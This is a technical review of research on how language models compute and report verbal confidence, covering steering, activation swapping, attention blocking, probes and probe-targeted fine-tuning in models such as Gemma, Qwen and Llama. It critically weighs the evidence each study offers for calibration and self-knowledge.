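Swapping avoids this problem because it inserts only values that occur on real questions. But researchers usually swap the whole vector at a token, which also transfers everything else that differs between the two questions. If the low-confidence questions are about more obscure subjects, the swap transfers the obscurity too.

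Blocking attention can reveal the route information takes. If cutting a link changes the report, that link probably carried useful information. If the report doesn't change, the information may have taken another route or crossed before the blocked layers. Blocking doesn't show what the information was about.

### Confidence stored beside the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* applied all three methods to Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer Google model, to test whether the model computes its confidence only when asked, or computes it while processing the answer and stores it for later. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a request for one of ten confidence labels and a final colon.

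The newline straight after the answer is important because it comes before the request for confidence. A token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the model must have formed any confidence signal in the newline's vector before the request.

The steering vector was the average activation for 25 answers labelled "Almost certain" minus the average for 25 labelled "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised reported confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effects peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at an earlier colon in the instructions. We would expect this order if the model stores confidence near the answer and retrieves it later.

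The team then replaced the answer's token vectors with averages from other questions, which lowered confidence to the bottom label on answers the model had been confident about. Restoring the newline's original vector at a single layer brought back part of the confidence, most at layer 25. Restoring the final colon's vector brought back nearly all of it, but only in later layers, as expected, since the model computes its output from that position. In a further test, replacing either position's vector with an average partly disrupted the reports.

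These results leave open whether the newline holds a confidence signal or a summary of the answer that later layers use to compute confidence. To test this, the team swapped newline vectors between high- and low-confidence questions. Vectors from low-confidence questions lowered the reported confidence, and vectors from high-confidence questions raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26.

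The paper concludes that the newline doesn't merely encode content that correlates with confidence. This conclusion is too strong, because the team matched the swapped questions on length but not on how obscure their subjects were. If later layers compute confidence partly from obscurity, the vector from an obscure question would also lower the reported confidence. The swap does show that information that varies with confidence passes through the newline and affects the report.

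### Tracing the route

The attention experiments give a more detailed picture of the route. With the ten-label prompt, the team counted how often blocking changed the label the model chose:

| Blocked link | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| All later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the newline can still read that token | 20% |
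| All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but the newline can still read the answer | 40% |

Blocking the final colon from the question and answer had no more effect than blocking it from an unimportant token. The paper takes this to rule out the model computing its confidence on request. Yet blocking the final colon from the newline also had no effect with this prompt. The team attributes this to the hundred or more tokens in between, which could carry the information instead. But then the first test could also miss a computation on request, because the model could compute its confidence from the question and answer at the request's tokens and pass it to the colon.

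Exempting the newline from the block gives better evidence. When the newline was the only later token that could attend to the last answer token, the share of changed labels fell from 50% to 20%. Much of the information behind the report can therefore pass through a token that comes before the request. But blocking all later tokens from attending to the newline left 80% of the labels unchanged, so the information can also take other routes.

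A much shorter prompt, asking for a digit from 0 to 9, left fewer indirect paths around a blocked connection. Blocking the final colon's attention to the newline now changed about 21% of the reports, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer still had no more effect than the control. These results make storage and retrieval a good explanation for at least part of the reported confidence.

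The same order of layers appeared when Gemma gave numbers from 0 to 100, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had weaker effects in Qwen. It's less certain that models store confidence whenever they answer a question. The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave before, which might itself encourage it to evaluate that answer. The vector at a newline in an ordinary conversation could differ because no such opening comes before it.

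### More than token probability

In Gemma, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained just 8.4% of the variation in reported confidence (r = 0.29). It should explain most of that variation if the reports were only a readout of token probability. Linear probes on activations at the newline explained substantially more, including variation that the log-probability missed. The team suggests that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

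Most of the variation in reported confidence was unrelated to token probability, but it didn't make the reports better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The reports had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the log-probability. Some of the variation was also unstable. Reported confidence correlated at 0.63 between a run with the instructions before the question and a run with them after the answer.

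The probes could also predict confidence and correctness from tokens where steering had no effect, including the token just after the newline. These tokens resemble h₃ in the invented model. Probing only these tokens would have shown agreement between the probe and the report, even though the tokens don't appear to drive the report.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The extra information in the report might concern what the model will do with its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examined how confidence affects whether a model answers or abstains. Models answered factual questions with four options, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

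The team steered Gemma 3 27B as it chose whether to answer or abstain. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

The effect is large but hard to interpret because of how the steering vector was built. The team compared high-confidence questions, where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining, with low-confidence questions, where the difference was small. Abstaining, the fifth option, had an average probability of 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The vector may therefore partly represent a tendency to pick the fifth option, which would change abstention even if the vector did not represent confidence.

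The study attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the fifth option, abstaining, had the highest probability. The shift in probability is therefore almost the same thing as the choice, rather than a separate step that explains it.

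Under the strongest low-confidence steering, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Declining most of the questions therefore improved accuracy on the ones it answered by only 5.5 percentage points, so whatever the steering changed was only loosely related to whether its answers were correct.

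The study's other evidence doesn't rely on this vector. In all four models tested, token probabilities predicted later abstention, even when recorded before the model had the option to abstain. In GPT-4o, their effect was about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty or any feature of the question's wording. Verbal confidence, also recorded beforehand, improved the prediction in every model, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

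The team also told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied that threshold. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence, measured by token probability, was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction until the threshold passed 80%, and the team tried 20 rewordings to find a suitable one. How a model acts on its confidence therefore depends on the prompt as well as its internal state.

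### Commitment as a rival to correctness

Kumaran asked directly whether reports are better at predicting a model's later choice to keep or withdraw an answer, or at predicting whether the answer is right. Besides the ten labels and the token probability, he used a third measure, a stated number from 0 to 100. For each measure, he calculated

gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

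Over eight combinations of model and question set, the median gap was 0.13 for the labels and 0.02 for token probability. It was 0.20 for the numbers, excluding one combination in which over 98% of the reports were 100. Four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, had a similar median gap for the labels, 0.16.

A report can show a positive gap even if it concerns only correctness. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right and keeps every answer above some cut-off. The estimate then perfectly predicts which answers the model keeps, but it can't perfectly predict which are correct, because even a well-calibrated model gets some answers wrong when it gives them a 70% chance of being right.

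The stronger evidence therefore comes from the labels after removing the part they shared with token probability. This remainder predicted the later choice with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Token probability, after removing the part it shared with the labels, still predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69 and also predicted the choice, at 0.63.

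A simple model gives the same pattern. Let verbal confidence be

V = T + D

where T is the evidence captured by token probability, and D is equally variable but unrelated to T or to correctness. If T correlates at 0.5 with correctness, V correlates with it at 0.5/√2, or 0.35. If the model's tendency to keep an answer simply follows V, then D correlates at 0.71 with that tendency and at zero with correctness.

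Kumaran interprets D as commitment, meaning the model's readiness to stand by an answer, which isn't evidence that the answer is right. But D could also be a mistake in the model's estimate of correctness. A model that overrates its answers on familiar subjects would report high confidence in them and later keep them, so the mistake would predict its choices but not its correctness. Kumaran assumes that noise in a pure estimate of correctness would predict neither choices nor correctness, which is true only if the noise affects the report and not the later choice.

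The behavioural results can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a report could come from a real internal state that predicts correctness poorly. If Kumaran is right about commitment, part of that state isn't an estimate of correctness. A user who takes "90%" to mean a 90% chance of being correct would then misread the report even if it faithfully expressed the model's state.

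Kumaran also looked for this state in the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before it was asked whether to keep the answer. A linear probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so much of the signal forms later. All three confidence measures combined were about 0.12 worse than the probe at predicting the choice, so they capture only part of the information in the activations.

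The comparison between the two probes is somewhat uneven because one predicts the model's own later choice, while the other predicts correctness, which depends on facts the model may not have. The correctness probe would probably have a lower AUROC even if the model were trying to estimate correctness.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built one steering vector from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability. Kumaran then removed the first vector's component along the second, which left a direction specific to verbal confidence. Steering Gemma 4 along this direction towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model seldom abstained to begin with.

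This supports a link between verbal confidence and commitment, but doesn't show that the two normally share this direction. Kumaran took the vector from the token after the answer and added it to the last token of a later prompt, where it may act differently. The token-probability vector, with its component along the verbal-confidence vector removed, also changed how often the model abstained. The test covers only one model, because in Gemma 3 27B the two vectors were too similar to separate usefully (cosine about 0.80).

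### Components that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it report high confidence in wrong answers. They used two tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters each. They measured a model's preference for high confidence just before it wrote its report, by comparing its average score for numbers between 70 and 99 with its average score for those between 0 and 30.

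The researchers then replaced wrong answers with the right ones in the model's input. They kept the cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high numbers, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing the top 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. At least eight of the ten most important components were the same across question sets, though rewording the confidence request reduced the overlap to between six and eight.

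Changing the activations of the top ten components greatly reduced overconfidence. These are the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Change to the ten components | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Activations replaced with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE but made the Brier score worse, so the reports probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The steering subtracts the same vector on every question, so it can correct general overconfidence in the reports, but it isn't designed to identify which answers are wrong.

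A correction outside the model can also improve calibration. Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to accuracy, gave an ECE of 0.008 on the half of the PopQA questions not used to fit it. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods. They rightly present their improvement as further evidence that these components affect the report.

They also tested whether the components respond to correctness by substituting other answers for Qwen's. For example, Qwen had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", but the right answer was "politician". Across the selected questions, the preference for high confidence fell by 8.50 when they substituted the right answer, by 7.71 for another plausible but wrong answer such as "priest", and by 8.68 for an unrelated one such as "board game". They conclude that the components respond to the answer the model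 has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

The choice of questions weakens this conclusion. The experiment included only cases where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. If the model represented Feilden as an architect, it would rate both "politician" and "priest" as wrong, so the drop in confidence could reflect a mistaken estimate of correctness. In other cases, substituting the right answer raised the model's confidence. None of the ten most important components in those cases were among the first ten, so information about correctness may reach the report by a different route.

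### From agreement to a causal link

When a probe agrees with a model's reported confidence, researchers can replace the probed state with the state from another question. If the report changes as the probe predicts, the agreement becomes evidence that the state affects the report. The same test can be used on a model trained to state a probe's score. But researchers can make these comparisons and swaps without knowing whether any of the model's answers are right.

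Suppose that, for the invented set of five familiar and five unfamiliar questions, the model computes its report directly from a familiarity signal that the probe also measures. Replacing the signal on an unfamiliar question with one from a familiar question raises the report from 0.3 to 0.9, exactly as the probe predicts. The causal link is as strong as possible, but the AUROC is still 0.40 for both the probe and the report.

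## Training a model to state what a probe reads

Miao and Ungar made a model's confidence reports match a probe by steering the model while it ran. Fine-tuning can build the match into the model's weights, so that nobody needs the probe afterwards. Experimenters can also use fine-tuning to test directly whether accuracy follows agreement, by raising the agreement and then scoring the new reports against the answer key. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* (2024) used an earlier form of this idea, converting a small model's initial uncertainty estimates into probabilities and training the model to write them down.

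### Probe-targeted fine-tuning

Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, uses a correctness probe to supply the numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a correctness probe to the model's graded answers.
2. Write training examples in which the model's answer comes with the probe's score as its stated confidence, so a score of 0.62 becomes "62%".
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
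4. Test its reports on new questions.

The grades enter only through the probe. If the probe gives a wrong answer 0.9, the model learns to state 90% for it.

Cacioli applied this to eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, school mathematics and science questions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in every model except Qwen 72B, which he treats as an outlier. Before training, the models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%.

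In the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. These percentages depend on whether zero means chance performance or an AUROC of zero. If they are plain ratios of two AUROCs, stated confidence at chance already recovers 63% of a probe with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROCs themselves are easier to interpret. Their averages over six training runs per model were 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. A recovery above 100% means the trained model ranked answers better than the probe used to train it. This is possible because the probe reads one vector, while the fine-tuned network can use all its layers and may average out some of the probe's errors.

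The result is weaker for models of about 70 billion parameters. A two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap, reaching an AUROC of 0.797, but only when Cacioli computed confidence as an internal score from the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens.

The evidence on calibration is also indirect. Cacioli reports an ECE of 0.042, but only after correcting the scores with Platt scaling, so the model's uncorrected scores could have been far too high or too low.

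Cacioli interprets the improvement as the repair of a "routing problem", in which information about correctness exists but doesn't reach the token where the model states its confidence. When he swapped activations at that token, the effect was strong in both directions (91% and 89%), whereas swaps in the middle of the question did no better than chance. This shows where the trained signal reaches the output, but not whether training repaired an old route or built a new one, because fine-tuning rewards the model for producing the signal at exactly that token. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* starts from a similar routing hypothesis, which predicts that a model's self-evaluation already follows its uncertainty before task-specific fine-tuning.

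*Making LLMs Say What They Know* is a preprint with public code, posted in May 2026 on Zenodo, which doesn't review papers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the preprint as submitted to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Cacioli did all the repeated runs, and nobody else appears to have rerun the eight-model experiment.

### A parallel test on reasoning models

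Xi and colleagues developed the same idea in parallel, so they tested it independently rather than replicating his results. They used the reasoning models Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and fitted the probe to the last token before the answer, after the model had finished its reasoning. They then sampled 20 responses to each trivia question and replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's score.

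One response gave York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training example kept York as the answer but changed the confidence to 66. The team kept one response per question and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on these responses. Another model had first checked that the wording of each one suited its new confidence.

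| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trivia | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.825 | 0.928 |
| Qwen, three other factual sets | 0.542 | 0.113 | 0.715 | 0.783 |
| Ministral, trivia | 0.247 | 0.029 | 0.669 | 0.887 |
| Ministral, three other factual sets | 0.634 | 0.140 | 0.636 | 0.783 |

These figures are for the numbers the models wrote, with no later correction. When the team fine-tuned Qwen on the same kind of responses but kept the original confidence, the ECE outside trivia was still 0.522, so the improvement came from the new labels. On factual questions with short answers, a good probe can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate.

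### A failed prediction and a later rescue

A month before the eight-model preprint, Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B without a probe, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He calls this the model's self-consistency, but he counted right answers using an answer key, so in effect he trained the model to state its accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet its target would be 5%.

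Cacioli registered his plan and a stopping rule before he collected any evaluation data. He predicted that training would raise the AUROC of the model's reports on 1,000 new questions. To avoid training on wrong answers, he kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | Planned training | Training on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the report | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
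| Questions answered correctly | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Reports near 100% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

The prediction failed, which under Cacioli's rule meant stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with a target of 5%, so almost every remaining example trained the model to write 95%. He then departed from the plan by dropping the filter and training on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model hadn't merely learned a format.

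The rescue is reasonable evidence that this model can learn to write a number that separates right from wrong answers on new trivia questions. But it is a single run on a single model, and he chose its design after seeing the first one fail. The model also did not learn graded confidence. It wrote 5% or 95% on 992 of the 1,000 questions. It was right on 22.3% of the questions where it wrote 5% and 77.1% of those where it wrote 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. That is still better than the roughly 0.4 we would expect from a model that nearly always states 95% or more and is right 57% of the time.

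Training also changed the model's answers, so the reports before and after training aren't about the same answers. Accuracy fell by about as much with the filter as without it, so learning from wrong answers can't be the whole cause. But on MMLU, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. A 23-point gain from trivia training is unlikely to reflect new ability, especially since the trained model answered in a different format, which Cacioli read with a different parser. The shuffled version is a poor control on MMLU because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable.

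Cacioli describes the rescue as compressing a signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into a single report. That signal is the count of right answers, so its near-perfect AUROC comes from the answer key and doesn't measure what the model could have known. The best linear probe on the original model, with an AUROC of 0.837, is a fairer standard, and the trained reports came fairly close to it without a probe.

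### What models learn from their own accuracy

To examine what such training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The prediction comes from a linear probe trained together with the network, much like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), so it is an internal score, not a written report. On topics left out of training, its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training. Part of that difference may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number.

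Yax and colleagues then compared the trained score with how consistent each model's answers would be:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

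For Qwen3.5-9B trained and tested on arithmetic, the score correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. For the same model trained and tested on medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resemble the training questions, while the medical ones come from new specialties such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their scores also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the score was to consistency relative to accuracy.

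On questions far from the training data, the score is high when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. On the medical questions, Qwen's score never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy on many of them was close to zero. The score's correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still useful, but it hides the score's failure to flag these consistent errors, which a user would most want it to catch.

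Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn to read how concentrated their own probabilities are, which works on any subject, and also learn which kinds of question they get right, which helps only near the training data. An outside observer could also learn the second. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, the score still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy, which suggests that the two have different sources. The role of distance from the training data is less certain, because arithmetic differs from medicine in other ways. For instance, the size of the numbers in a sum shows how hard the sum is, but the name of a disease may not show how hard a question about it is.

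Xi and colleagues found the same problem in written reports. They asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the original model chose the same wrong answer every time, its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe's score averaged 0.67. The model trained on the probe stated 0.69 on its own consistent errors, compared with 0.91 when it was consistently right. Training reduced the overconfidence, but 0.69 is still far too high for answers that were right only 6% of the time.

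### Agreement that training puts there

After probe-targeted training, a correlation between report and probe mainly measures how well the training worked. The table shows this for Xi and colleagues' trained version of Qwen, with the correlations calculated after averaging over each question's samples.

| Questions | Correlation of report with probe | AUROC of report | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
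| TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.928 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.90 | 0.881 | 0.898 |
| NQ-open | 0.82 | 0.796 | 0.817 |
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the report still follows the probe closely, with a correlation of 0.76, but neither ranks answers well. At that correlation, the bound guarantees that the report correlates positively with correctness only if the probe's correlation with correctness is above 0.65. A probe with an AUROC of 0.67 has a correlation with correctness far below that.

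The team also trained a version of the model on the confidence it had previously stated. On all four sets, its reports followed those earlier values more closely than they followed the probe. A model can evidently learn to state whichever score it is trained on, so agreement with that score after training is not evidence of self-knowledge. Success on new questions does show that the model can compute something like the score from its input, but a predictor that reads only the text might do that too. An experimenter could check by training one copy of the model on a text-only predictor's scores and another on scores from a different model's probe. If these copies' reports were as accurate as those of a copy trained on the model's own probe, then using the model's own activations would have given no advantage.

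Training a model for agreement can fail to produce it. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) gave three tuned models pairs of replies that differed only in stated confidence. They trained the models to prefer the reply whose confidence matched the token probability of the answer, without using the answer key. The average gap between stated confidence and token probability fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 23 to 49 for Mistral-7B and from 39 to 44 for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma's improvement may partly reflect a collapse of its stated confidence toward high values, since both of its scores were mostly above 90% from the start.

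A report that only copied a probe would share the probe's limits, including its failures on new domains. Trained models don't always copy the probe exactly. On 500 mathematics problems, Xi and colleagues' trivia probe ranked answers well but had an ECE of 0.398, while the trained model's reports had an ECE of 0.053. But the model got 90% of these problems right, so consistently high confidence reports would have looked well calibrated.

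### Whether the probe was needed

Fitting the probe already requires graded answers, so an experimenter could skip it and train the reports on the grades. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a version of the Brier score. The model gives a probability q(c) to each confidence level c it could state, and the loss is

Σ q(c)(c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss for stating c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on c, so the model does best by stating the level closest to p.

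Xi and colleagues compared both kinds of training on Qwen3-14B. These are the averages over the three factual sets other than trivia:

| Training target | Starting model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | base | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | base | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Probe score | tuned | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.154 |
| Right or wrong, with ConfTuner | tuned | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

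The probe's scores were clearly better targets than the share of right answers, even though that share more accurately estimated how often the model would get a training question right. In a further test, the team kept the spread of the accuracy labels but ranked the examples as the probe did, and this alone lowered the ECE from 0.228 to 0.145. They suggest that a probe's scores reflect only what the activations encode, which the model can learn to state, while the raw share includes differences that the model can only memorise question by question. Their results fit this explanation but, as they acknowledge, don't prove it.

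The comparison with *ConfTuner* is less favourable to the probe. The main version of the probe-based method had a lower ECE than *ConfTuner*, but it started from the base model. When both methods started from the tuned model, *ConfTuner* did better on all three measures outside trivia, though only slightly on ECE, while training on the probe's targets gave better results on trivia. *ConfTuner* was trained only once, so the small differences might not appear again in further runs.

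The probe method produced more coherent responses. About a fifth of responses stated a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of these cases with *ConfTuner*, which trains only the final number, and in 0.1% with the probe method. But Xi and colleagues had rewritten both numbers in their training examples, and an experimenter could do the same with labels that don't come from a probe.

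A probe may be most useful when few graded answers are available, because once fitted it can score answers that nobody has graded. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only 160 trivia questions to fit a probe that worked reasonably well. Xi and colleagues gave *ConfTuner* the same 10,000 graded questions they had used to fit their probe, so their comparison doesn't test this advantage.
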